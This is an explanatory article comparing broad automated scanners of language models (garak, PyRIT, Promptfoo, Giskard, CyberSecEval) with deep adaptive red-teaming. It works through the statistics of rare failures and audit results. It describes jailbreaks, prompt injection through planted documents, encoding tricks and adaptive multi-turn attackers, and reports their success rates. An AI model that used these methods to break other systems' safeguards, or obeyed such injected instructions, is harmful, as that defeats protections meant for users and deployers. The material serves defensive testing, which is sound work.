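# Broad automated scanning and deep adversarial testing of language models: what each finds and misses

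## How a scanner works, and what breadth and depth mean

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Companies build these models into chatbots, coding assistants and agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence), and train them to refuse certain requests and follow certain rules. This training sometimes fails, so before a release, and often after it, testers try to find out what the model will do for a user who wants it to misbehave. There are two main ways to do this. One is to run a scanner, a program that sends many test prompts across many categories of weakness and scores the replies automatically. The other is to have a person or program keep pursuing one goal, changing the approach after each refusal.

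Broad scanning and deep adversarial testing are both forms of red teaming. Computer security borrowed the term from warfare to describe people attacking a system to expose its weaknesses. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) uses it for eliciting undesirable behaviour from a model through interaction, typically in a dialogue. According to OpenAI's *Red teaming* guide, ordinary evaluation measures whether a system behaves as intended, while red teaming tests how it handles abuse and unexpected inputs.

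A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes and that gets a model to do something its rules forbid, for instance by framing the request as role-play. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone other than the user. The attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against the user's interest. Giskard's *Scan Vulnerabilities*, the guide to another scanner, gives the example of a bank's support agent. Customers paste statements and letters into the chat, so anyone who can plant a sentence in one of those letters can get instructions to the model. Some scanners also count a user's own attempt to override the developer's instructions as prompt injection, so the category is wider in some tools than in others.

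### A garak run from start to finish

Garak is a free scanner that the chip maker Nvidia maintains with outside contributors. Derczynski and colleagues based its design on Nmap, a 1997 program that discovers the machines and services on a network by sending packets of data and analysing the responses. Garak sends prompts instead of packets. Nmap's user does not need to know beforehand what is on the network, and Derczynski and colleagues wanted garak to allow the same kind of exploration of an unfamiliar language model, rather than test it on topics known in advance. The analogy is weaker when it comes to judging responses. Network services follow published protocols, so Nmap can check a response against a clear standard. A model's reply is free text that can differ each time, and whether it counts as a failure depends on what the model's owner allows.

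A scanner first connects to its target, which garak calls a generator. The target can be any system that takes in text and returns text, such as a commercial model accessed through an API, a model on the tester's own machine, or a finished application with its filters and tools in place.

Probes are sets of test prompts, each designed to find one kind of weakness. garak had more than 190 of them by late 2026, and a default run uses every active one. Some test for jailbreaks, toxic text, or leaked training data. Others test whether a model recommends software packages that do not exist, as some models do (an attacker can register the invented name and wait for victims to install the package). garak's *Writing a Probe* guide calls for at least about thirty prompts per probe, because a percentage from a single prompt means little. The program also collects five replies to each prompt by default,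 since a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. With 190 probes at that minimum, a full run would yield 190 × 30 × 5 = 28,500 replies.

The tester can switch on what garak calls buffs, which lowercase, paraphrase, encode or translate a prompt before it is sent. Derczynski and colleagues compare them to fuzzing, the practice of feeding a program many altered inputs to see which break it.

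Detectors decide which of the 28,500 replies are failures, because there are too many for people to read. Each probe specifies its own detectors, and a component called the harness passes the replies from the probe to them. Derczynski and colleagues show a sample run against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, with ten replies per prompt, that registered 11,426 hits. In one, the probe asked whether 7253 is a prime number. It is, but the model answered no and listed false factors, and a detector named DontStartNo registered the failure. In another, the model answered a request for code that reads a system's password file, and a detector named AnyCode registered the hit. A detector of this kind checks whether a reply contains code, not whether the code would work or harm anyone.

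At the end of a run, garak writes a full record of prompts, replies and scores, a separate log of the hits, and a summary page. The probes carry tags from several published lists of risks, including the Top 10 for language-model applications from OWASP, a software security organisation, and the tester chooses which list supplies the headings. Derczynski and colleagues show a GPT-4 run under the OWASP headings and warn that grouping the probes differently changes the top-level results and where failures appear concentrated.

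The number of bad grades in a report depends on how its probes are grouped. Under the rule in garak's *Reporting* guide, grades run from 1 (worst) to 5, and the combined grade is the lowest in the group, so that an average can't hide one serious failure. Suppose a model does badly on three probes that each hide a request in encoded text, one for a slur, one for private data and one for malicious code. If the report groups probes by technique, all three fall under one heading and produce one bad grade, but if it groups them by harm, the same replies produce three. A manager who reads only the top of the page would therefore get a different impression of the same model depending on the grouping.

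### Fixed prompts, live attackers and kinds of detector

Scanners differ in where their prompts come from. A fixed probe is a list of prompts written in advance that stays the same whatever the target answers. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that an audit on a set plan is brittle and reaches only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Once a set of fixed prompts is public, developers train against it or it ends up in training data, so scores rise while the set becomes less representative of current attacks over time.

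An adaptive attacker reads each reply before writing the next prompt. The garak paper describes a very simple one, built from GPT-2, a small model from 2019. It was trained to write the human side of recorded conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model from the AI company Anthropic, using only those where a toxicity classifier had flagged the model's side. In conversations of five exchanges, it drew flagged replies from all seven models it was tested on. The rates ranged from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 and 2.9% for GPT-4 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B, an openly available model. The attacker adapted very little, because it saw only the latest reply. The percentages are rough, because the same off-the-shelf classifier, whose quality the paper calls unknown, both selected the training data and scored the results.

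One case falls between the two, and people easily mistake it for adaptation. A model can write new prompts for a particular application, and these may fit the target well, but the attack isn't adaptive if the model doesn't use the target's answers to revise them.

Detectors also vary. The simplest is a string match, which looks for particular words in the reply. It is fast, and anyone can check what it does, but it catches only what its author foresaw. A classifier is a model trained to recognise one type of output, such as toxic language. A judge is a language model that reads the reply and decides whether it is a failure. It can take context into account, but its errors are less predictable. A false positive is a harmless reply that the detector counts as a failure, and a false negative is a real failure that it misses. Precision is the share of reported failures that are real, and recall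 is the share of real failures that the detector reports.

As of late 2026, most well-known tools mix these methods. garak combines fixed probes with adaptive ones, and according to its *FAQ*, most of its detectors use a classifier or look for keywords.

PyRIT comes from Microsoft's own red team. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025)

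Microsoft's PyRIT moved one team from fully manual probing to red teaming with automated support. Its scanner runs scenarios, which Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* guide describes as packages of attack strategies, prompt sets and scoring rules. One family of scenarios is named after garak and contains encoding tests. Some strategies send a single message, and others hold a conversation that adapts as it goes. Microsoft's *PyRIT* documentation lists language models, a commercial content filter and the user's own rules as scoring options. *Securing Your AI Agents Before They Ship* (vsriramdas, 2026) counts more than 53 prompt sets, more than 70 converters that alter prompts, and six attack strategies, and notes that users still have to assemble the pipeline themselves.

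Promptfoo, also open source, uses plugins to generate hostile inputs for particular weaknesses, and strategies to deliver those inputs. It has 157 plugins, according to its *Red Team Plugins* page, and some of them draw on prepared datasets. Its *Architecture* page describes a loop in which a model writes an attack, the program tries it, and, if it fails, the model uses the earlier attempts to write another. The loop stops at the first success or after a maximum number of attempts. Detectors and a judge score the replies.

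Giskard has changed the most. Its older open-source scanner relied on nine sets of basic heuristic tests, according to *New LLM vulnerability scanner for dynamic & multi-turn Red Teaming* (Rivera Campos, 2025), which announces an adaptive scanner for paying customers. The current open-source version also has adaptive attacks. Two of its seven generators replay public datasets, and two hold conversations that push step by step towards a forbidden goal. A judge scores everything. Meta's CyberSecEval is less adaptive. It is a suite of benchmarks on cybersecurity risks, made up largely of prepared test cases, with code-analysis rules or a judge to score the answers.

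A tool's name is a poor guide to how thoroughly it tested a model. If a Giskard user limits the scan to single messages, the program drops the two conversational attacks and cuts the others to one turn, but the result is still called a Giskard scan.

### Breadth, depth and the numbers that describe them

Breadth means spreading attempts over many categories, techniques or parts of a system. Depth means making many attempts at one goal or with one technique, usually while learning from each failed attempt. More of one leaves less room for the other within the attempt budget, which is the number of tries a test allows per goal or in total. Coverage is the share of items on a stated list that a test exercised, or the share in which it found a failure, and the figure has no meaning without the list.

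The attack success rate is the share of test goals that the detector counts as achieved. It depends on the number of tries behind it, and also on how one adds them up. garak reports a pooled rate, the share of all replies that were failures, alongside a figure called hit@k, the chance that at least one of k tries at a prompt succeeds. If a prompt received n replies and c of them were failures, then

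hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The program averages this over the prompts. Take five prompts with five replies each. If every prompt succeeds once, the pooled rate is 20%, hit@2 is 40% and hit@5 is 100%: an attacker with five tries always gets through. If one prompt succeeds all five times and the other four never do, the pooled rate is again 20%, but hit@5 is 20% as well. The pooled figure cannot tell these two models apart.

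"Broad" has at least three meanings, and vendors' probe counts tend to combine them. A test may look for many kinds of harm, such as hate speech, malware or bad medical advice. It may use many techniques, such as role-play, encoding or persuasion over many messages. Or it may reach many parts of a system, including the documents a model retrieves, the tools it can use and the records it can open.

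A test can be wide in one of these senses and narrow in the others. A scanner that sends plain requests for two hundred forbidden things covers many harms with a single technique, and a model that refuses plain requests will pass it. Promptfoo's division into plugins and strategies roughly separates harms from techniques. Garak's developers are moving toward a similar separation. Garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* guide separates an attack's technique from its intent, the behaviour it tries to elicit, so that one technique can carry many intents. The number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty techniques, twenty harms and five entry points make 2,000 combinations, so a budget of 10,000 attempts allows five for each.

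### What the makers promise, and what they do not

Derczynski and colleagues argue for scanning because manual red teaming is inefficient, hard to replicate, and dependent on skilled practitioners, who are scarce. A scanner lets a security team with no background in machine learning run known attacks against its own system, and garak's stated aim is to lift the "LLM security poverty line". Aracan (2026), in *Red team your AI model with garak*, writes for someone who has shipped an internal chatbot and wants to test it today on hardware they already have. The software is free, though each probe uses computing time. Running tests at scale is also useful to experts. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* notes that many repetitions help a team estimate how likely a failure is, which a single conversation cannot do.

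Probably the strongest argument for scanning is that a team can run the same tests before and after a change and see whether an old weakness has come back. Giskard's attack-writing model produces a different suite on each scan, so a fair comparison requires the team to save the first suite and run it again. Even then, the judge evaluates the replies anew. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* guide warns that none of the scanner's scores is stable over time, and that a newer version will most likely give the same target a worse summary score. It recommends comparing only runs with the same version and settings. Reusing the same prompts makes runs easier to compare, but developers have had longer to train against those prompts than against new ones.

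Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that no scan can give a comprehensive answer, because nobody can list all the weaknesses of even one language model. They meant their tool, garak, to support human assessment, and they thought it pointless to treat its results as a benchmark. Later versions compare a target with a set of recent models and can summarize a run as one number, but the developers call it a security risk to rely on that number instead of the report.

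Of a scanner's limits, detection affects the figures most directly. Replies vary as widely as text itself, and each new model produces new forms of output. According to the 2024 paper, measuring a detector precisely may require people to label replies separately for every model. The developers have since tested some detectors against labelled replies, but garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* guide acknowledges that they have not tested all of them. For untested detectors, the confidence intervals in a garak report assume perfect detection. A narrow interval then shows that the program collected many replies, but the detector may still have misclassified them.

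The 2024 paper excludes the system around the model, including code execution and poor access controls, and recommends other security tools for those. Garak can now connect to whole applications and has probes for agents, but this only partly fills the gap, because a scanner that exchanges messages with an application may never trigger the tool or open the record where the damage would occur. What counts as damage also depends on the setting. Derczynski and colleagues argue that a model without a policy has no failure mode, because it has no rule to break. Context-aware scanning addresses this by first checking whether the target will show a behaviour without an attack, so that a tester can tell what the attack added. As of July 2026, its developers still called it experimental and incomplete.

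## What probability says about spreading or concentrating attempts

Five attempts for each combination of harm, technique and entry point are usually enough to expose a frequent failure but not a rare one. If a model fails in one reply out of five, five attempts have about a 67% chance of exposing the weakness. If it fails in one reply out of a hundred, the chance is about 5%.

### What a clean run proves

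Suppose every attempt has the same chance p of producing a failure, and no attempt affects another. One attempt then comes back clean with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all come back clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

After n attempts with no failures, the tester still doesn't know the failure rate p but can calculate an upper limit on it. The limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that would give a 5% chance of n clean attempts in a row, found by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For large n it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons for n above 30, as a reminder that a complication rate of zero in a finite number of patients does not mean zero risk.

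After 300 clean probes, a failure rate of 1% is still possible. A model with that rate would pass all 300 about one time in twenty, and it would fail about 100 times a day if it handled 10,000 similar requests daily. To lower the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a million, a tester needs three million clean probes. Even at that rate, a model that receives a million queries a day would produce one harmful output a day on average, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*.

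The 3/n limit also holds only if attempts are independent, and a scanner's attempts often aren't. A garak probe with thirty prompts and five replies to each yields 150 replies, which would put the limit at 2%. But if failure depends mostly on the prompt, the five replies to one prompt are nearly the same test repeated. The 150 replies are then worth little more than thirty independent attempts, and the limit is about 10%. If the detector also catches only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n.

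More important, the limit applies only to inputs like those in the test. A tester who finds no failure in 300 randomly sampled conversations from a bank's chatbot can apply the 1% limit to that chatbot's conversations. If the 300 prompts come from a scanner's list instead, the limit covers only prompts of the kind on that list and does not carry over to what an attacker might write next month.

### Dividing 3,000 attempts

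Suppose a tester has 3,000 attempts and 30 categories of weakness to test. One category contains a real weakness, but the tester does not know which. The tester could spread the attempts evenly, giving each category 100, or put all 3,000 into one category chosen at random, which has a 1 in 30 chance of being the right one.

| Failure rate of the weakness (p) | Found with 100 attempts in every category | Found with 3,000 in the right category | Found with 3,000 in a category chosen blind |
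|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87% | nearly 100% | 3.3% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 95% | 3.2% |
| 0.001% | 0.100% | 3.0% | 0.099% |

Spreading attempts evenly usually finds the 2% weakness but has only a 9.5% chance of finding the 0.1% weakness. Concentrating them on one category finds the 0.1% weakness 95% of the time if the tester picks the right category. If q is the tester's confidence in that choice, concentrating is better when q × 95% exceeds 9.5%, so the tester has to be more than about 10% sure where to look. That is three times the chance that a blind guess is right, but it isn't demanding for someone who knows the system. For the 2% weakness, the tester has to be more than 87% sure, so concentrating is rarely worthwhile.

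If a tester considers all categories equally likely to contain the weakness, spreading attempts is at least as good as concentrating them, because each further attempt in the same category adds less. Attempt number n + 1 matters only if the first n failed, so it adds p(1 − p)^n to the chance of discovery. For the 0.1% weakness, the first attempt in the right category adds 0.1 percentage points and the 3,000th adds 0.005. Moving attempts from a category that has had many to one that has had few therefore improves the chance of discovery. The gain is tiny for extremely rare weaknesses, as the last row of the table shows, because 3,000 attempts are too few for the returns to diminish much.

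A tester with a hunch can favour one category and still test the others. Suppose the tester gives one category a 10% chance of holding the 0.1% weakness and divides the remaining 90% equally among the other 29. Spreading the attempts evenly finds the weakness about 9.5% of the time, and so does putting them all in the favoured category. The best division, with 1,231 attempts in the favoured category and 61 in each of the others, finds it 12.4% of the time. At that division, one more attempt would be equally likely to find the weakness in any category.

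The example has only one weakness, which favors concentrating attempts. If ten of the 30 categories each held a 2% weakness, an even spread would find between eight and nine of them on average, while a tester who put every attempt into one category would find one at most. But failures in some categories do more harm than in others, so a tester might reasonably use most of the attempts on a category where a failure could bankrupt the company.

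### Prompts do not all fail at the same rate

So far we have assumed that every attempt in a category has the same chance of success, p. In practice p varies from prompt to prompt, which is why two models with the same pooled failure rate can differ widely in hit@k.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, take this variation into account when predicting what a persistent attacker will achieve. They describe the spread of p across goals with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. It follows that the share of goals still unbroken after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α depends on how many goals are very hard to break. Knowing the attack success rate after n attempts, a tester can estimate it for a larger N:

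ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α.

For example, if α = 0.4 and half the goals are broken after 100 attempts, the formula gives about 80% after 1,000. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per goal to predict success rates at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. Their fitted values are specific to one combination of attacker, target, judge and set of goals, and need refitting when any of these changes.

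Many prompts that look safe produce rare failures. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to five openly available models. When Llama-3.1-8B replied once to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful reply. After 10,000 replies to each, 74.0% had produced at least one. Part of this rise may come from the judge's false positives, which accumulate just as real failures do. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag 63% of safe prompts at least once over 10,000 replies. But Olmo-3-7B reached only 17.9% under the same judge, which suggests that false positives explain only part of Llama's 74.0%.

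A sweep with only a few replies per prompt can still show where to look more closely. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tested 5,694 prompts on the small model Qwen 2.5 7B, first with five replies each and then, in a separate run, with 150. The overall failure rate was nearly the same in both runs (7.50% and 7.54%), but the number of prompts with at least one failure doubled from 771 to 1,554. Five replies per prompt were enough to estimate the overall failure rate, but too few to identify the prompts that produced the failures.

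They then trained a classifier on the wording and meaning of the prompts, using only the five-reply results, and had it rank the 4,923 prompts that had looked clean. The top tenth of the ranking contained 25.4% of the failures that the longer run later exposed, 2.54 times as many as a random tenth would contain. For a second model, Gemma 3n E4B, the figure was 1.87 times. Ranking Qwen's clean prompts by their similarity to prompts that had already failed did almost as well, at 2.40 times. Some of the "hidden failures" are probably detector errors, because the judge agreed with a human on only 80% of 200 replies. Even so, the result suggests that sweeping first, then using the rest of the budget on prompts similar to those that failed, is a practical way to reach the 10% confidence that depth requires.

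### Attempts that learn from failure

An adaptive attacker changes the calculation, because p is no longer the same from one attempt to the next. If the attempts succeed with chances p₁, p₂ and so on, each given that the earlier ones failed, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

When the tester learns something useful from each refusal, later attempts are more likely to succeed than earlier ones. An extra attempt can then be worth more than the one before it, so the argument for spreading attempts may no longer hold.

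Suppose one of 30 categories contains a weakness. The first attempt in that category has a 0.1% chance of finding it, and each failed attempt there raises the chance of the next by 0.02 percentage points. Spreading 300 attempts evenly puts ten in each category and finds the weakness 1.9% of the time. Putting all 300 into one category chosen at random finds it 3.3% of the time, because 300 attempts in the right category are almost certain to succeed. With fixed probes, the chance stays at 0.1% per attempt, and spreading does slightly better, at 1.0% compared with 0.9%. Learning from failed attempts can therefore justify concentrating them, even when the tester has no idea which category contains the weakness.

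The advantage depends on the budget. With 3,000 attempts, the same learning attacker has 100 for each category and finds the weakness 67% of the time by spreading. Concentrating on one category chosen blind still succeeds at most one time in 30. An adaptive tester needs enough attempts in each category to learn from, and beyond that, further attempts there add less and less. How quickly real attackers learn has to be measured, and a bad one may learn nothing or keep repeating an approach that the target already refuses.

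Deep testing can also mislead readers about ordinary risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that a search that optimises for failure may find one too rare ever to occur in use, and may also miss failures by searching the wrong part of the system. A failure that took 5,000 refinements to produce is evidence of what a determined attacker can do, but weak evidence of what will happen to ordinary customers.

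### Weaknesses that the test cannot reach

If no prompt in a fixed set can trigger a weakness, p is zero for that set, and 1 − (1 − 0)^n is zero for every n, so more attempts will not help. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, gives an example from fuzzing ordinary software. A flaw in a phone app may appear only when the battery is low, and a tool that cannot simulate a low battery will never find it. Similarly, a scanner that never triggers an agent's tool will not find a flaw in that tool.

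Small changes in wording can greatly change the chance that a prompt produces a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to create jailbreaks. For one request, the estimated chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful reply was about five in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in a thousand with the most harmful rewording. No practical number of repetitions would have exposed the failure with the original wording, while a few thousand repetitions of the reworded request probably would. This gives testers a reason to try many wordings of the same request, a kind of breadth that a count of harm categories does not measure.

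Leaving out a technique has a predictable effect on a worst-case measure. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, write R(c) for the share of scenarios in which a target holds out against the best attacker limited to technique class c. If C contains all the classes and S only those in the test, then

min R(c) over S ≥ min R(c) over C.

Leaving a technique out of a test can make the target's worst-case result look more robust or leave it unchanged, but it can't make the target look weaker. This is because the lowest value in part of a list cannot be lower than the lowest value in the whole list. Suppose a target resists role-play in 95% of scenarios, encoding in 90%, and a technique that the tester left out in 40%. The tester reports a worst case of 90%, but the true figure is 40%.

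Even the minimum over all classes may be too favourable, because different techniques can succeed in different scenarios. If two techniques each break 10% of scenarios, with no overlap, the target withstands either one alone in 90% of scenarios but withstands an attacker who tries both in only 80%.

Most scanners report an average success rate, which falls when ineffective techniques are added. If one technique succeeds 60% of the time, adding nine that never succeed lowers the average to 6%, although the target is no safer. A broad sweep can therefore make a model look good by including many attacks that don't work, and a narrow one can do the same by leaving out the attack that does.

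An attacker can also include a technique without testing it thoroughly. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test by Google in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the attacker was limited to a single technique, which disguises where a piece of text comes from, the model resisted in only 36%. An ideal attacker with every technique available would do at least as well as one with a single technique. The general attacker did worse, so it evidently had not used the technique fully.

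### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

The failures a sweep finds also give some information about the ones it missed. If almost every failure is of a kind that has turned up many times, the tester has probably seen most of what this scanner can find. If many kinds have turned up only once, the scanner would probably find more kinds if it kept running. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces an exact version of this idea to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher.

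The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next attempt shows a new kind of failure is

f₁ / n,

where f₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once in n attempts. If 12 kinds of failure appeared once each in 3,000 attempts, the estimate is 12/3,000, or 0.4%. The reasoning is easy to follow by setting one attempt aside and comparing it with all the others. It shows a kind that the others lack only if that kind occurred exactly once. Twelve of the 3,000 attempts pass this test, so about 0.4% of attempts bring something new.

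Twelve is a small count, and chance variation alone makes anything from about 0.2% to 0.7% plausible. Guarantees that hold for any mix of kinds are much looser. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates one for independent samples. Its margin includes the term √(ln(4/γ)/n), where γ is the accepted chance of being wrong. For 3,000 attempts and γ = 5%, that term alone is 3.8 percentage points, more than nine times the 0.4% estimate. Like a garak grade, the estimate also depends on how the tester groups failures. Broader categories can leave fewer kinds that appear only once, which lowers the estimate for the same replies.

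Marcel Böhme brought the estimate into software testing to help decide when to stop fuzzing. *Assurance in Software Testing* describes his meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps to certify medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough, and researchers relied mostly on their own experience to decide when to stop. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) approaches the problem like an ecological survey of rainforest insects. Each test input is a captured insect, and what the program does with it is the species. The number of species caught only once gives an idea of how many remain uncaught.

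This works even when the fuzzer has found no bug, because Böhme counts program behaviours, such as the paths an input takes through the code. An input that triggers an unseen bug would count as a new behaviour, so the chance of a new behaviour is an upper limit on the chance of a bug. Language models have no obvious equivalent of a path through the code. A tester who counts only failures and has found none gets a useless estimate of 0/n, or zero, and must use the 3/n limit instead. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the method to machine-learning systems in use by setting a minimum number of observations for each condition a system meets, so that it counts conditions with too little data as well as those with none.

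Böhme tested the estimators on six programs over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing and found reasonably low bias, even though the fuzzer adapted as it ran. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) later reported less encouraging results for fuzzers that use feedback from the program to choose their next inputs. Such a fuzzer becomes more likely to reach a given error during the run, so estimators that assume a constant chance substantially underestimate the risk. An engineer who relied on them might stop a campaign that needed to run orders of magnitude longer. The same caution should apply to adaptive red-teaming programs for language models.

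The estimate can also be far too high when many new behaviours appear in the same run, as Lee and Böhme (2025) show in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*. In an example they constructed, a single run enters an unexplored part of a program and raises the number of behaviours seen once from 4 to 1,021. After 100 runs the formula gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. They instead count the runs that contain at least one such behaviour, which gives an estimate of 0.03. In tests on real programs, this method cut the median error to a fifth. A scanner would face the same problem if one successful jailbreak produced a reply with a slur, an invented quotation and someone's address, and three detectors each recorded a new kind of failure.

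None of these corrections covers an attacker who works differently from the scanner. The 0.4% is the chance that the next prompt from the same source, checked by the same detectors, shows something new. In Böhme's terms, it covers only this fuzzer or an attacker with one of similar power, and only flaws that the tool can recognise. A person with a different idea may find on the first try a failure that the scanner would meet once in a billion attempts.

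### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

Good–Turing estimates apply only to the next attempt. A company about to release a model wants to know how bad the worst of millions of queries will be, after testing only a thousand. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, proposed a way to estimate this. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the bad behaviour in reply, instead of recording whether it did. This distinguishes a query with a one-in-a-million chance from one with a one-in-a-hundred chance, even when neither has produced a visible failure.

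Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. For many distributions, if S(ψ) is the share of queries scoring above ψ, log S(ψ) falls along a nearly straight line once ψ is high enough. They fit the line log S(ψ) = aψ + b through the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The worst of n queries should then score about −(log n + b)/a.

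As a simplified example, suppose the worst query in a hundred has a 10⁻⁶ chance of causing a failure and the worst in a thousand has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and a straight-line extrapolation shrinks it by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The tester can then forecast, without having seen a failure, a chance of about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

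For the main test, Jones and colleagues had a model generate 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used two Claude models and their base versions, fitted the line on 100, 500 or 1,000 queries, and forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by 2.4, a factor of about 250. The main method came within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so a minority of very large misses must account for much of its average error. When it forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, it came within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Underestimates give false reassurance, and the main method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

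A factor of 50 is a large error for anyone deciding whether to release a model, though it is better than reading a clean test as zero risk. The main test also measured the probability of only one fixed harmful sentence per substance, which is quick to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies and checked them for a revealing keyword. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, and forecasts of whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time were right in 75% of cases.

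Measuring such small probabilities directly takes a great many replies, but later methods need fewer. Angell and colleagues alter a copy of the model so that it complies more readily, sample from the copy, and weight each reply by how likely the original was to produce it. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples but requires access to the model's internals. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, keep the original model and repeatedly shift the sampling budget towards partial replies that seem likely to end in failure.

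Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same source and assumed that attackers do not adapt, though they acknowledge that real attackers may change their queries in response to the model. Their forecasts therefore extend a scanner's result to a larger number of similar prompts. Like the Good–Turing estimate, the forecasts do not account for an attacker with a new technique.

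The forecasts can also help a tester divide a budget. Jones and colleagues tested this on the choice between a cheap model that writes many attack queries and a better one that costs 10 to 100 times as much per query. They sampled 100 to 1,000 queries from each, forecast the worst query each would produce for the same money, and chose the model with the higher forecast. Over 223 settings the choice was right 63% of the time, against 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options actually differed by more than a factor of 100, it was right 79% of the time. In one case the expensive model wrote more dangerous queries and improved faster with scale, but the forecast correctly favoured ten times as many queries from the cheap one.

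## What audits of scanners found

All of these estimates start from a scanner's own count of failures, and the only way to check that count is to read the replies. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues at Fujitsu Research of Europe did this for garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024), published at a workshop in 2025. They chose the four from fifteen open-source tools for the quality of their tests, frequent updates and active communities. They ran about 5,000 prompts against Cohere's Command R, Meta's Llama 3 8B, Mistral Small and OpenAI's GPT-4o, and labelled 1,045 attacks and replies by hand.

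### Four scanners against four models

Each scanner has its own names for its attacks, so Brokman and colleagues sorted them into common categories. Context-and-continuation attacks are meant to draw out prejudice, harmful content or private information. Gradient-based attacks add character strings that an algorithm has computed from a model's internals. Code-generation attacks are meant to produce malicious or insecure code. The table gives each scanner's reported attack success rate in per cent, with the margin of error in brackets as Brokman and colleagues printed it.

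| Scanner and category | Prompts | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak, jailbreak | 802 | 73% (17.2) | 39% (10.7) | 59% (16.3) | 55% (16.8) |
| garak, gradient-based | 41 | 48% (0.12) | 36% (0.1) | 51% (0.05) | 50% (0.2) |
| garak, context and continuation | 2,852 | 23% (26.4) | 21% (15.4) | 25% (13.2) | 11% (13.2) |
| garak, code generation | 252 | 74% (18.3) | 46% (16.6) | 82% (14.5) | 65% (15.2) |
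| PyRIT, single-message jailbreak | 310 | 8% (0.01) | 7% (0.03) | 30% (15.8) | 9% (8.9) |
| PyRIT, conversation | 20 | 31% (0.1) | 9% (22.7) | 19% (0.2) | 45% (16.9) |
| Giskard, jailbreak | 90 | 57% (11.1) | 10% (12.6) | 18% (7.2) | 8% (3.1) |
| Giskard, context and continuation | 100 | 40% (9.1) | 20% (15.6) | 16% (0.2) | 26% (11.2) |
| CyberSecEval, code generation | 757 | 10% (19.3) | 14% (18.1) | 14% (19) | 20% (19.8) |
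| CyberSecEval, jailbreak | 251 | 51% (13.3) | 45% (10.7) | 47% (12.1) | 49% (14.3) |

Which model looked weakest depended on the scanner. GPT-4o had the lowest attack success rate of the four models under Giskard's jailbreak prompts, at 8%, and the highest in PyRIT's conversations, at 45%. The PyRIT figure comes from only 20 starting prompts, so chance could move it by about 20 percentage points either way.

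A model's overall score, even on a single scanner, depends on how the categories are weighted. Command R's failure rate on garak was 55% if each of the four categories counts equally, but 37% if each prompt does, because most of garak's prompts are in the category where the model did best.

Scanners can test different things under the same category name. For code generation on Command R, garak reported 74% and CyberSecEval 10%. Garak tested the model with requests for malware, while CyberSecEval mostly used ordinary programming tasks and checked the code for known security flaws. A model can refuse every request for malware and still write insecure code, so the difference in scores doesn't show that garak is the better scanner.

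The models and tools all date from 2024, and the tools have changed considerably since. PyRIT produced no report in 2024, and Brokman and colleagues had to build some of its attacks themselves from its instructions. By January 2025, PyRIT included several published attack strategies, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. Giskard's attacks and judge worked only with OpenAI's GPT models in 2024, and the tool has since added adaptive attacks. Garak has grown from just over 20 pairs of attacks and detectors to more than 190 probes, although the two counts use different units. The 2024 success rates are therefore a poor guide to what these tools would find today.

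### Better attacks or looser detectors

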